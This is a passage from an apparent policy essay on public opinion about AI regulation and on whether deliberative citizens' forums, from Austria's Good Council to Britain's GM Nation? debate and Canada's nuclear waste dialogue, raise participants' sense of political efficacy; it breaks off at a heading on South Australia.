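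Researchers disagreed about whether politicians would take up AI. Battiston and colleagues found that party leaders in the three countries they studied had hardly mentioned it on Facebook or in their election programmes. They thought this was sensible, because most voters held moderate views and nobody knew who would win or lose from the technology. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, expected politicians to take it up. In their November 2023 survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians, the largest group (37.5%) thought AI would replace workers' skills and harm consumers, and favoured taxing and regulating it. They warned that politicians could easily exploit such beliefs.

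The midterms support the findings of Borwein and colleagues, but the partisan pattern differs. In their data, Americans who saw AI as a threat to workers were more likely to have voted for Donald Trump in 2020. In 2026, according to CBS, most opponents of data centres backed Democrats, although most Republicans did not want one nearby either. Opposition to AI is not yet confined to one party, so a determined politician from either side could still win support by taking it up.

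The salience argument is strongest for the parts of AI policy that never appear on a ballot. Nick Penniman of Issue One, a political reform group, said in the webinar that technology companies want light rules and will "play both sides of the aisle" to get them. Leading the Future's affiliates supported candidates from both parties, which can keep a group's access to government whoever wins. Penniman was still calling for a federal agency to evaluate AI systems before companies release them. Mamo admitted that nobody yet had a robust set of policies to offer workers who feared for their jobs, which makes it hard for voters to press for specific legislation.

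The industry can lose even when the public pays little attention, because other organised groups still follow the issue. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a provision meant to discourage states from regulating AI. State officials of both parties had campaigned against the provision, which few voters can have known about. Low public attention is therefore a better guide to which groups will take part in a decision than to which will win.

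Powerlessness may still be part of why salience is low, since voters who trust neither party on AI have little reason to let it decide their vote. Others may simply care more about the cost of living. Pollsters could tell the two groups apart by asking people who want AI regulated why the issue did not affect their vote. The answer would matter to campaigners, because voters more worried about the cost of living may respond to a vivid case like the Hugging Face incident, while those who trust neither party probably need a candidate with a believable plan or a measure they can vote on themselves.

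## Whether deliberative forums raise people's sense of influence

Deliberative forums give people more help in making decisions than ballot measures do, and advocates of these forums hope that members will also come to feel more capable and more influential. Research has found that members often become more confident that government responds to people like them, but seldom more confident in their own political ability.

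### How a mini-public works

The Good Council for Redistribution met in Salzburg for six weekends between March and June 2024. Marlene Engelhorn, an heiress who thought the Austrian government was doing too little about wealth inequality, started it to encourage public debate and decide who should receive a €25 million endowment. *The Good Council* (Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked and how it affected its members.

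The organisers invited 10,000 randomly selected residents of Austria aged 16 or over, and roughly 1,400 volunteered. An algorithm then picked 50 members and 15 substitutes to resemble the population while keeping the volunteers' chances of selection as equal as possible. This two-stage method is consistent with the OECD's standards for citizen deliberation. Members received €1,200 for each weekend, and the organisers provided childcare and interpreters. An invitation might raise external efficacy slightly by showing recipients that somebody wants their opinion, but it probably does little for people who ignore it.

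Briefings and expert hearings usually come next. Members of the Good Council spent most of the first two weekends learning about wealth, inheritance and tax from academics, campaigners and practitioners, and also considered philosophical ideas about fairness. Internal efficacy could rise at this stage, because members pick up the facts and vocabulary that make politics easier to follow. It could also fall if they find the subject harder than they expected.

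Members then meet in small groups to discuss what they have learned. Facilitators keep the discussion on topic and try to make sure that everyone gets to speak. The Good Council's six groups covered subjects such as housing, health and education, and reported back to the full meeting. Internal efficacy is probably most likely to grow at this stage, because members who hear others take up their points have direct evidence of their own competence.

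The council then had to agree on its decisions. Under the rule members adopted on the first weekend, anyone could record a concern without stopping a proposal. A serious objection halted the discussion until the group resolved it, unless the objector was content to have it noted. Watching 50 strangers reach agreement this way might strengthen collective efficacy too.

The last step is the official response. Unusually, members of the Good Council knew that their decisions about the money would take effect, because a legally binding trust held it. But the council was a private initiative, and no government had promised to act on its views about tax. Governments that run forums generally promise less than a binding say over money. Lisbon City Hall, for example, promises to receive the proposals of its citizens' council, keep members informed, and invite them to meetings where city departments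 assess whether the proposals are feasible.

External efficacy should depend more on how officials respond than on any other step in the process. Yet researchers often give members their final questionnaire just after the forum ends, before officials have had time to act, so the answers largely reflect members' reactions to officials' promises.

### More faith in government, but not in oneself

Nabatchi (2010), in *Deliberative Democracy and Citizenship*, looked for what she calls the "efficacy effect" at a one-day meeting in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, in December 2004. About 1,100 people discussed children's health, education and safety at tables of ten to twelve, each with a facilitator and a laptop for sending ideas to a central team. Local decision-makers took part and pledged to consider the results. The organisers recruited people to match the county's demographics, but hundreds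 of others joined without being recruited, so this was not strictly a mini-public.

Nabatchi matched 93 participants surveyed before the meeting with 93 similar people surveyed at the end. External efficacy was 0.31 standard deviations higher in the second group, so the average person after the meeting scored higher than about 62% of people before it. Internal efficacy was only 0.07 standard deviations higher, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

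*The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens' Assemblies* reports the same pattern from Lisbon, with a stronger design because the city government selects council members at random, which creates a natural experiment. Those who attended two full days of discussion gained external efficacy, knew more about the issue and considered it more important. They also became more trusting, although the researchers describe that result as exploratory. Internal efficacy did not rise, and members became no better at recognising how hard it is to make decisions collectively. The results held for two editions of the council.

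Nabatchi's explanation for the difference is that family, schooling and experience form people's sense of their own political competence over many years, while their view of government responds to events. Data from the American National Election Studies fit this account. Between 1952 and 2008, the share of Americans who agreed that politics can seem too complicated for "a person like me" stayed between 59% and 74%. The share who agreed that people like them had no say in what the government does ranged from 27% to 56%, and it fell from 53% to 29% between 1996 and 2002. If external efficacy can change that much in six years, a good forum could plausibly raise it in a weekend, but a scandal could undo the gain as quickly.

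Nabatchi also suspected that a single eight-hour event was too short to make people feel more competent, and that several events might succeed. The Good Council casts doubt on this. Its members met for six weekends. Afterwards, just over 40% of members correctly estimated how much of Austria's wealth the richest 1% own, compared with about 15% of volunteers whom the algorithm had not picked. But members' political efficacy was 0.05 lower than the other volunteers' on a scale from 0 to 1. Internal and external efficacy were both lower, though only the internal difference came close to statistical significance. Eight months later, the two groups no longer differed in efficacy, though members still knew more about wealth.

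Disslbacher and colleagues think external efficacy may not have risen because the council had no ties to political institutions, so members had no sign that politicians would take up their proposals. This is plausible, given that Lisbon's council belongs to the city government and decision-makers were present in North Carolina. In Germany, 435 constituents from six electoral districts met their members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, in citizens' assemblies. *The Impact of Citizens’ Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* reports substantial gains in their political efficacy, trust and participation compared with 2,748 other constituents. The Austrians controlled €25 million, far more than most forums do, yet reported feeling no more influential. But the usual questions about external efficacy concern politicians, so members may have felt a kind of influence that those questions do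 not measure.

Evidence from German towns also suggests that officials' commitment matters. Geissel and Hess (2017), in *Explaining Political Efficacy in Deliberative Procedures*, gathered more than 300 case studies of participatory budgeting, in which residents propose how a town should spend part of its money, and Local Agenda 21, in which they draw up plans for sustainable development. Few case studies contain statistics that can be averaged, so Geissel and Hess converted the written accounts into data and looked for conditions associated with higher efficacy. Gains were more likely in towns that had a formal participation plan and staff responsible for involving citizens. Such a plan sets out what residents, politicians and officials can expect of one another, and it applies regardless of who is mayor.

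About 90% of the consultations in those case studies relied on people who chose to come, so they are not direct evidence about mini-publics. Geissel and Hess also treated efficacy as a property of the whole group, so their result does not show whether residents felt more capable or merely better heard. A town that writes a participation plan may already have had a responsive government.

The wider literature is more mixed than advocates tend to suggest. People Powered, a group that promotes public participation, summarized nearly 70 studies in *Impacts of Citizens' Assemblies* and concluded that assemblies reliably increase members' efficacy. Geissel and Hess, however, cite some studies that found gains, others that found little or no change, and a few in which efficacy fell when people met with disagreement, as Hibbing and Theiss-Morse would have expected.

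When forums raise efficacy, they usually raise the external kind, which did little to bring adults into politics in most of the panel studies. A member of an AI assembly might leave with a better opinion of her government but be no more likely to attend a public hearing about police use of facial recognition. The German assemblies are an exception, since their members did become more active in politics. Meeting one's own representative may draw people into politics more than meeting experts does, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

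Participants in North Carolina had some reason to feel more influential, which is the test Draper and Turow would apply. They later had access to evidence that the meeting had helped to increase funding for school nurses and to set up a committee to press for children's interests. Nabatchi thinks this may have affected their answers two years later. If so, these results probably did more than the discussion to sustain their confidence.

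### Who comes, and what happens to them later

All these findings describe people who agreed to take part. About six in seven of the Austrians invited did not register. Those who registered had been more politically active than the general population, averaging 0.50 compared with 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1 that covered activities such as signing petitions and demonstrating. They also supported redistribution more strongly. The algorithm could balance the council by age, income and education, but it could select only from people who had registered.

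But volunteers do not always feel more influential than other people. The Austrian volunteers had about the same political efficacy as the population. People who had signed up for the North Carolina meeting had less of both kinds of efficacy than their neighbours, perhaps because children's services mattered to them or because the organisers had worked hard to reach them. In *What democratic legitimacy?*, by contrast, Falanga found that members of Lisbon's first council in 2022 started with high efficacy.

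*Relatório de Avaliação Terceira Edição do Conselho de Cidadãos de Lisboa*, an evaluation of Lisbon's third council by Duarte, Fernandes and Pereira (2024), reports that the city recruits through publicity and invitation letters. The city did not reserve places by occupation or schooling, and *Who Participates in Deliberative Democracy (and Does it Matter)?* reports that members, like elected politicians, more often had white-collar jobs and more formal education. Random selection from such a pool allows a fair comparison of members with other volunteers, but it cannot show how two days of discussion would affect, for example, a cleaner who has never been to a public meeting.

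*Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy?* (2024) reports that efficacy rose among members of Poland's national assembly on energy poverty. Members who were dissatisfied with democracy or held radical views changed no differently from the rest, so discontent alone need not prevent someone from gaining. But all of the members had accepted an invitation to take part, which a fatalist might decline.

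The comparisons are another weakness. Nabatchi interviewed 138 people by telephone before the meeting and collected paper questionnaires from 525, fewer than half of those who came, at the end of the day. Anyone who left early because they were dissatisfied is missing from the second group, and people may answer more positively on paper at the end of a lively event than to a stranger on the telephone. She did not survey non-participants at that point, so she could not rule out that the whole county had become more confident in its officials. In the German experiment, people could decline to join the assembly, so the 435 who came may already have differed from the 2,748 in the comparison group.

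A lottery among volunteers removes most of these problems, so the Lisbon and Austrian results deserve more weight than the others. Even a lottery can mislead if losing it disappoints people, because their disappointment would look like a gain among the winners. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*, an earlier version of the Lisbon paper, describes a partial safeguard, which was to compare members with other people and also compare the same people's answers before and after.

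Few researchers have followed members for long. Nabatchi wrote to participants after two years, and 140 of 863 replied. Their external efficacy was still about 0.20 standard deviations higher than participants' had been before the meeting, a borderline statistically significant result, and the gain in internal efficacy was too small to distinguish from chance. Because only 16% replied, the respondents could easily have been those who remembered the meeting most fondly. Disslbacher and colleagues got replies from more than half of the council's members after eight months and found no remaining effect on efficacy.

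### What a hundred people do to a national average

If an assembly of 100 people raised each member's efficacy by 0.3 standard deviations, about what Nabatchi found for external efficacy, the average across a country of 50 million adults would rise by less than a millionth of a standard deviation. Michels (2011), in *Innovations in Democratic Governance*, studied citizen participation in several Western countries and similarly concluded that the benefits are noticeable only to those who take part, and that often very few people do.

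Some advocates want mini-publics held often enough that every citizen could serve at some point. Giving each of 50 million citizens one turn over 50 years would take a million members a year, or 10,000 assemblies of 100. At the Good Council's rate of €7,200 per member for six weekends, members' fees alone would come to €7.2 billion a year.

The cheaper way to raise average efficacy is through people who only hear about an assembly. If hearing about one raised a person's efficacy by 0.1 standard deviations, half of all adults, or 25 million people, would have to hear about it to raise the average by 0.05. By the Seattle panel's estimate, a rise of 0.05 in internal efficacy would increase later political activity by only 0.0035 standard deviations, and the same rise in external efficacy would probably not increase it at all.

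An assembly could still have a large effect by changing a law. But anyone who recommends assemblies to reduce widespread feelings of powerlessness has to show that news of them spreads and that people who hear it feel they have more influence.

### Hearing about a forum

Researchers use "spillover" to mean the lasting effects of mini-publics on their members as citizens, and their effects on people who did not take part. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2023) searched for every empirical study of spillover from mini-publics published before 2019 and found 60. They report some consistent signs that mini-publics can have long-lasting effects on members and noticeable effects on other people, but they judge the evidence for most kinds of spillover tentative because too few studies exist. People Powered is more confident, and describes consistent evidence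 that people who learn about an assembly trust government and their fellow citizens more and become more willing to engage in politics.

Many newer studies are survey experiments, in which people read about a forum and then answer questions. *Scaling up* (Germann et al., 2022) used this method to study whether mini-publics make the public see political decisions as fairer and accept them more readily. In other experiments, reading about a mini-public modestly increased people's trust in the government on the subject it discussed. One likely reason is that people see the members as ordinary citizens like themselves, and so feel represented.

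Most of these experiments leave out what the government did next, or describe a government that followed the advice. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, tested what happens when the government does not follow the advice. In June and July 2020 they surveyed 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Some read invented newspaper articles about 50 randomly selected citizens who had advised the Flemish government on how to spend €10 million on transport. Depending on the version, the government had adopted both, one or neither of the group's recommendations. Others read that the government had made the decision without a forum.

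When the government adopted both recommendations, readers trusted it on transport 0.20 points more on a seven-point scale than readers who had heard of no forum, and rated the process 0.64 points fairer. When it adopted neither, trust on transport was 0.26 points lower than with no forum, and the fairness rating was 0.64 points lower. Adopting only one also seemed to leave people less satisfied than holding no forum, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the question, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution.

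Ignoring a forum's recommendations therefore seems to do about as much harm as following them all does good, and governments often do not follow them all. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite a count of 55 mini-publics in which the authorities carried out every recommendation in about four cases in ten, some in five and none in one. If the public always learned the outcome and reacted as the Flemish respondents did, the average mini-public would slightly lower trust, by 0.02 to 0.11 points, and raise the sense of fairness by 0.03 to 0.12. A Spanish count of 39 participation exercises found partial adoption in eight cases out of ten, which would lower both averages.

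This calculation is rough. The forum was imaginary, the panel over-represented older, better-educated and politically interested men, and nearly a third of respondents did not engage with the articles as the researchers intended. Outside the experiment, most people never learn which recommendations a ministry dropped. The experiment measured trust and fairness, not external efficacy.

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found a similar reaction in a simpler experiment, described by Van Dijk and Lefevere, in which one person divided $20, kept $17 and gave the participant $3. Participants who could have their say before the decision, with no effect on the amount, judged the decision-maker less fair and were less satisfied than those who could not speak. A government that holds an assembly on AI in the workplace and then does what it had already planned could expect the same resentment, at least among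 people who followed the process.

Oregon has tried to solve both the lack of publicity and the problem of officials ignoring a forum's advice. Its Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, brings together about two dozen voters for several days to examine a measure on the state ballot. They write a short statement of the facts and arguments they found most important, and the state prints it in the pamphlet it mails to voters before the election. The statement reaches voters when it is useful, and because they decide on the measure themselves, no official can ignore the panel's work. By helping people understand a confusing measure, the statement might even raise their internal efficacy, which attending a forum rarely seems to do.

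John Gastil, who co-wrote the Seattle panel study, and Katherine Knobloch have studied the review closely and written a chapter on its long-term effects for Jacquet and colleagues' book. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite research by Knobloch and others among the work suggesting that mini-publics could build political support well beyond their members. But voters who read the panel's statement probably already follow politics more closely than those who did not, so simply comparing the two groups would exaggerate the statement's effect.

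Oregon's method also requires a ballot measure for the panel to examine. A panel could have written a page for voters in any of the 41 places that decided on data centre measures in November 2026. But most rules on AI come from legislatures and agencies, where a panel would have to persuade officials.

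## Forums on genetic engineering and human enhancement

Governments began putting questions about genetic engineering to citizen panels in the 1980s, and these panels had to persuade officials to act on their conclusions. Like AI, genetic engineering is technical, and a few large companies own much of the technology. Organisers' promises to members ranged from a direct route to parliament to the mere circulation of their reports.

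### Denmark's consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, which advised the Danish parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and agriculture. In a consensus conference, 10 to 15 lay people study a technology over several weeks, question experts and write a report they can all accept. The Board advertised for volunteers and picked a varied group from the replies, which is less rigorous than a lottery. According to Cobb's *Creating informed public opinion* (2011), the Board takes the panel's recommendations to parliament and distributes them to the press and the public. Panel members therefore know beforehand who will receive their work.

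After the 1987 conference, the Danish parliament left the genetic engineering of animals out of a national biotechnology research programme, and admirers of the method often credit the conference. They may be right, but Danish politicians were already wary. They had passed one of the world's first laws on gene technology a year earlier, so they might have refused the funding even without the panel's advice. Bütschi and Nentwich surveyed such exercises in 2002 and found that they rarely had a demonstrable effect on political decisions.

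Researchers also seldom measured how such conferences affected their members. Cobb found very few studies on science and technology that had tried to. The Danish model's reputation therefore rests largely on its design. Organisers elsewhere copied its panel more readily than its link to parliament.

### Britain's GM Nation? debate

In 2003 the British government sponsored a much larger exercise, on genetically modified (GM) crops. The dispute over GM food was already bitter. Shops had withdrawn a GM tomato paste, campaigners were destroying trial fields, and the "mad cow" disease crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official science. In 2001 the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, a government advisory body, recommended a public debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially.

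Margaret Beckett, the minister responsible, accepted the advice in 2002. She committed the government to a "genuine, balanced discussion, and also to listening to what people say", according to the debate's official evaluators in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005). *On evaluating the GM Nation?* (Horlick-Jones, Walls and colleagues, 2006) describes the pledge as a promise to take lay views into account alongside those of expert advisers. Ministers had not promised to follow the public's views.

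An independent steering board, with members from across the spectrum of opinion on GM farming, oversaw the debate from 3 June to 18 July 2003. Anyone could attend the meetings. About 1,000 people came to six national meetings, and councils and voluntary groups held more than 600 others, bringing estimated total attendance to 20,000. The board received 36,553 completed questionnaires on paper and through its website. It also recruited 77 people, chosen to reflect the population, for ten small groups that met twice. In the two weeks between meetings, members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries of what they found.

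The recruited groups were a check on the open meetings, which probably attracted people who already had strong views. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* reports that just over half of the open participants wanted no GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. The recruited groups preferred delay and were less sure of their views. Over the two weeks, they became more convinced of GM's possible medical benefits and more worried about its risks. The steering board concluded in September 2003 that people were generally uneasy about GM and that there was little support for growing GM crops commercially soon.

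The wider public was less hostile than the people who took part in the debate. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports a survey of 1,363 people that the evaluators commissioned just after the debate, in which 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Earlier polls had found 56% opposed in February 2003 and 46% in June. The main change was that more people had no firm view, perhaps because GM had faded from the news. Attitudes hardened in the meetings, but this does not seem to have spread to the wider public.

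### Taking part while expecting to be ignored

At the six national meetings, 620 people completed a short questionnaire from the evaluators. Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of a normative framework for evaluating public engagement exercises*, report that most thought the meetings were fair. About 78% agreed that the format had let them have their say, and 61% felt that the organisers were not promoting a particular view. But 72% did not expect the government to take their feedback seriously, and 80% thought the debate had come too late to influence policy. More than half suspected a hidden agenda. According to The Open University, some people saw the debate as a smokescreen for a decision the government had already made.

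These questions come close to measuring external efficacy, and people answered them before the government had responded to the debate. The evaluators did not ask the same people beforehand, so it is unclear whether the meetings made them cynical or they arrived that way. At the North Carolina meeting, people left with more external efficacy after local decision-makers had pledged to consider the results. Beckett's pledge was similar, but it came from a national government that many people already distrusted on food safety.

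These sceptics all attended despite their doubts about the government. About two-thirds of them had degrees, compared with a fifth of the population, so most probably felt competent to take part. This fits the panel studies, in which internal efficacy predicts participation better than external efficacy does. The questionnaires could not reach people who had the same doubts but less confidence in themselves and stayed away.

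In the survey of the general public, only 29% felt able to control any risks that GM food posed to them, while 45% did not. Some 55% lacked confidence that the government regulated GM food adequately, up from 41% in a smaller survey in July 2002. Over the same year, the share who wanted ministers to consult them personally on GM policy rose from 27% to 45%. One would expect that share to fall if distrust led to resignation. Few of those who wanted to be consulted can have gone to a meeting, however, since the 20,000 people who attended were only about one Briton in 3,000.

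### Whether the debate changed the decision

On 9 March 2004, Beckett announced that the government would oppose the commercial growing of GM beet and oilseed rape anywhere in the European Union under the methods used in its trials (Hansard, 2004). It would agree in principle to one herbicide-tolerant GM maize, on two conditions. Farmers would have to grow it as in the trials, or in another way that did not harm the environment. The company would also have to study changes in herbicide use on ordinary maize and submit new evidence if it wanted to renew its European licence in 2006.

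There was little support in the debate for growing any GM crop soon, but ministers approved one anyway. Their decision followed the government's farm-scale trials, which compared the effects of GM and conventional crops on farmland wildlife. The main results came out after the debate closed, so participants did not have the evidence that mattered most to ministers. Rowe and colleagues judged the debate's influence to be minor and saw no clear input from it in the later policy.

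The opposition spokesman, John Whittingdale, asked Beckett what the point of the debate had been. He quoted leaked minutes of a Cabinet sub-committee that had settled the matter nearly a month earlier and noted that the public was "unlikely to be receptive". Beckett replied that the commission that proposed the debate had never meant it as a referendum. Whittingdale also said the debate had shown that 90% of the public opposed commercial GM crops, but that figure covered only the people who filled in questionnaires, so a minister who wanted to discount it could easily do so.

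The debate may have affected the rules for the maize more. Beckett told Parliament that the debate and other evidence of public opinion showed that people wanted strong regulation, rules for growing GM and other crops in the same area, and clear labelling. She proposed a code of practice with legal force for GM farmers, and said that the GM industry would have to fund any compensation for non-GM farmers who lost money. Three weeks later Bayer CropScience gave up the maize, which it owned. The company blamed government constraints that had made the crop "economically non viable", according to *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK*, a report from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. The government then thought it unlikely that farmers would grow GM crops in Britain for the foreseeable future.

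If the debate made the constraints stricter, it helped to keep GM crops out of British fields. But the advisory commission had itself recommended a code of practice, and the condition about herbicide use answered a scientific objection to the trials. Ministers would probably have imposed most of these rules without the debate, so the 72% who expected the government to pay little attention were largely right. People who opposed GM crops got the outcome they wanted, but through a company's commercial decision, with little sign that their contributions had brought it about.

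### An American forum with no official audience

In the United States, researchers ran consensus conferences largely on their own initiative. Patrick Hamlett and Michael Cobb studied small conferences on GM food whose members worked partly online, and concluded in 2006 that using the internet did not in itself prevent good deliberation. They also examined "polarisation cascades", in which members of a minority adopt the majority's view because of its numbers rather than its arguments.

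Hamlett and Cobb then worked on a more ambitious project, the National Citizens' Technology Forum, which met in March 2008 at six sites across the country. Its topic was human enhancement, meaning the use of new technologies to improve healthy people's abilities. University researchers ran the forum with federal money from the National Science Foundation. They advertised for applicants and offered a $500 stipend. More than 350 people applied, and the organisers chose 89, aiming for variety and trying to exclude anyone with an interest group's agenda. The group was only roughly representative. About 44% were Democrats and 9% Republicans, because hardly any Republicans had applied.

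Of the 89 people chosen, 85 came to the first meeting. The group at each site met for a weekend, and members from all six sites then held nine two-hour online sessions, where they could question experts. Each group then met again to write a report that all its members could accept. By the end, participants answered an average of 5.3 of six factual questions correctly, up from 4.0 at the start. They had also become warier of enhancement. Opposition to implants that send information from one person's brain to another's rose from 30% to 51%, while support for implants that detect disease early stayed at 89%.

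Cobb asked members the standard questions about efficacy before and after the forum. Internal efficacy, their sense of their own capability, rose from 14.51 to 15.26 on a scale from 4 to 20, about a quarter of a standard deviation. External efficacy, their sense that the government is interested in them, fell from 6.78 to 6.60 on a scale from 2 to 10, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Trust in other people rose slightly, though the change was only borderline significant.

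The evidence for these changes is weaker than for the Lisbon and Austrian forums, where researchers could compare members with people who had lost a lottery. Cobb had no comparison group and could compare the answers of only about 70 people. The forum also coincided with a hard-fought presidential primary season, which could have affected either kind of efficacy. He used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a significant change in the predicted direction. But he had expected external efficacy to rise, so its fall is less certain than his result suggests.

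Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, found that many participants mentioned gaining some personal efficacy, but most thought of the forum as a research project and did not expect it to have much wider effect. A majority also criticised the online sessions as chaotic and said some of their key questions went unanswered.

They were right that the forum had no link to policy. The organisers had told recruits that it would produce recommendations for policymakers, according to *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a chapter on how the forum worked. But no policymaker had agreed to respond, and the organisers could promise only to circulate the reports. In March 2009 researchers briefed a group of members of Congress interested in nanotechnology and handed out summaries. Participants in Colorado wrote an open letter urging their own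 representatives to listen to the recommendations. There is no sign that either effort changed a law or regulation.

### Why the split between the two kinds of efficacy matters

Adding all of Cobb's questions together would have shown a modest gain in efficacy and hidden the fall in external efficacy. This result is the reverse of the one from Lisbon and North Carolina, where officials were involved and only external efficacy rose. The simplest explanation is that weeks of study can show people that they are able to handle a hard subject, but only officials can show them that anyone is listening. The Good Council in Austria fits only half of this explanation, since six weekends of work did not raise its members' internal efficacy.

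Cobb saw the split as a warning that forums without a link to policy risk undermining the confidence they build, because people who feel capable and then find that nobody listens may stop trying. The panel studies suggest a milder result, in which higher internal efficacy increases political activity very slightly and lower external efficacy reduces it little.

Gamson's hypothesis suggests a more hopeful reading, because he thought capable but distrustful people were the most likely to mobilise. The Colorado letter looks like an example. The group had learned that they could form a view on a difficult technology, and they had good reason to think no one would act on it unless they pushed for it. However, only one of the six groups seems to have done this, and a letter is a small step. The other groups may have felt just as capable but thought their part in the study was over.

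### Forums on editing human genes

In the 2010s, a technique called CRISPR made genome editing, which lets scientists change DNA at chosen points, much cheaper and more precise. *Framing Our Biological Futures* (Quach, Barlevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the main American forums on using genome editing in people. Baylor College of Medicine, Arizona State University and Boston's Museum of Science ran them with money from the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency. The forums drew 150 people to day-long events in Boston, Phoenix and Waco and a fourth event online.

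The organisers recruited largely through museum mailing lists and the advertising website Craigslist. This brought in too many liberals, so they advertised the online forum in conservative cities. Even so, 45% of participants were liberal and 18% conservative. People sat at small tables with a facilitator and discussed one of four imagined futures, such as one in which private profit drove the technology and nobody regulated it. At all four forums, participants became less willing to accept gene editing for looks, such as eye colour. Those who met in person also turned against improving strength, vision or intelligence, but the small online group did not. Support for regulation, already very high, rose at three of the four forums.

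Most participants believed that public involvement leads to better decisions and that ordinary Americans have few chances to influence those decisions. Members of the 2008 forum left with a similar attitude, although participants may well have held it before they arrived. When the report appeared in March 2022, the organisers still planned to turn the results into policy proposals and take them to government agencies, but they had not arranged for any agency to reply.

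Before the forums, the same researchers held focus groups that began with American health care in general and mentioned genome editing only at the end of the first day. None of the six groups saw genome editing as a priority. They worried more about the cost of treatment and about people who could not get any. The organisers would not have learned this if they had asked only how to govern genome editing. People can therefore feel listened to on a question without having had any say in choosing it.

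Britain held a citizens' jury on editing human embryos in 2022. Its 22 members all had first-hand experience of genetic conditions, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute, a Californian research centre, so the jury was not meant to resemble the population. After four days, most voted to ask the government to consider changing the law to allow embryo editing for serious conditions. The vote did not bind ministers. Such a jury can show officials what the people most affected think, but it gives the rest of the public no reason to feel represented.

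The most ambitious plan is for a global citizens' assembly. The political scientist John Dryzek and colleagues proposed it in *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, a 2020 article in *Science*, which pointed out that a practice banned in one country may move to another. The assembly would have at least 100 members, none of them scientists, policymakers or activists working in the field, according to Science in Public's *Why plumbers and teachers should have a say on designer babies*. The University of Canberra's centre for deliberative democracy set out to convene it with partners in other countries. Participedia, an online database of public participation, lists the assembly as ongoing, with the citizens' juries in Britain and Australia as its components, but there is no sign yet that the global assembly itself has met.

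Such an assembly can be organised. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* reports that a global citizens' assembly on food finished its work on 14 March 2026, and that its 105 members agreed on 22 calls to action. Getting governments to respond is harder. A Danish panel could expect a hearing in its own parliament, but there is no world parliament to receive a global assembly's report. Its members would depend on many separate governments, none of which had asked for their advice.

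## Forums on nuclear waste and nuclear power

Nuclear waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so a forum on it usually has a budget and is part of the search for a site. Several countries have also given communities near a proposed site the right to refuse it, so their experience can be used to compare asking a sample of citizens for advice with giving a whole community a veto.

### Canada's dialogue on values

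Canada's nuclear industry had long planned to bury used reactor fuel deep underground. In 1998 a federal review panel found the idea technically sound but said it lacked broad public support. A 2002 law required the main owners of used fuel to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), which had to study the options and recommend one to the government.

As part of that study, the NWMO and the think tank Canadian Policy Research Networks brought together a representative sample of 462 people in 12 cities, according to the NWMO's *National dialogue on values*. The participants discussed the values that should guide the choice, rather than engineering or locations. The NWMO's *Citizens' Dialogue on the Long-term Management of Used Nuclear Fuel* (2004) set out those values and the participants' advice. One value was adaptability, meaning that later generations should be able to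 change course as knowledge improved.

The NWMO published a draft in May 2005, revised it after six months of public comment, and recommended a plan called Adaptive Phased Management. NWMO's *Selecting Canada's plan for used nuclear fuel* describes the plan as starting work now but leaving room for new technology. The fuel would still go into a deep repository, but in stages, and only where the NWMO could find an informed and willing host. The federal government adopted the plan in June 2007.

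The industry therefore got the outcome it had wanted. In *Strategic Action in Nuclear Waste Disposal*, Durant calls this "strategic adaptation", in which an organisation appears responsive while steering towards an option it already preferred. He borrows the term from a similar criticism of SKB, the company that manages Sweden's nuclear waste.

Durant is probably right about the repository. The dialogue had a better chance of influencing the conditions attached to the repository, such as the slower pace, but the 1998 panel's finding had already put the NWMO under pressure to win public support. No one can tell how much of the change came from the 462 participants, and no one seems to have published a measure of whether they left feeling more influential.

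### Britain's committee and what ministers accepted

In 1997 British ministers refused permission for an underground laboratory near Sellafield, the complex in Cumbria that holds most of the country's radioactive waste. The refusal ended the existing plan for a deep repository. In 2003 the government asked a new Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) for recommendations that would protect people and the environment and "inspire public confidence". CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee combined a technical assessment with ethical questions, experience from other countries and a wide programme of public engagement. The committee consulted groups of citizens, but it was not a mini-public because its members were appointed.

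After two and a half years of engagement, the committee published 15 recommendations on 31 July 2006, according to an announcement reproduced in Stop Hinkley's *CoRWM publishes final recommendations for long term management of radioactive waste* (2006). The first was to bury the waste between 200 and 1,000 metres underground as soon as practicable, while maintaining public confidence. IEMA's *Radioactive waste disposal plan* (2006) reports that ministers accepted this in October, along with the need for safe storage in the meantime. A later UK Government response noted, however, that the Scottish Government did not support geological disposal and that Wales was reserving its position.

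The UK Government (2006) said it was satisfied that the recommendations did "inspire confidence and are practicable", citing how the committee had worked. This judgement about procedure doesn't establish that the public had become more confident, or that those consulted felt listened to.

Deep burial had been the plan before 1997, so its acceptance is weak evidence that the engagement influenced policy. The committee's recommendations on choosing a site were a bigger change. Earlier officials had picked sites themselves and then faced protests, but the committee said that communities should volunteer and be able to withdraw up to an agreed point. The government adopted the voluntary approach in 2008, but even without the committee's advice, ministers might have copied Sweden and Finland, which already let municipalities refuse a repository.

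### South Australia's jury says no

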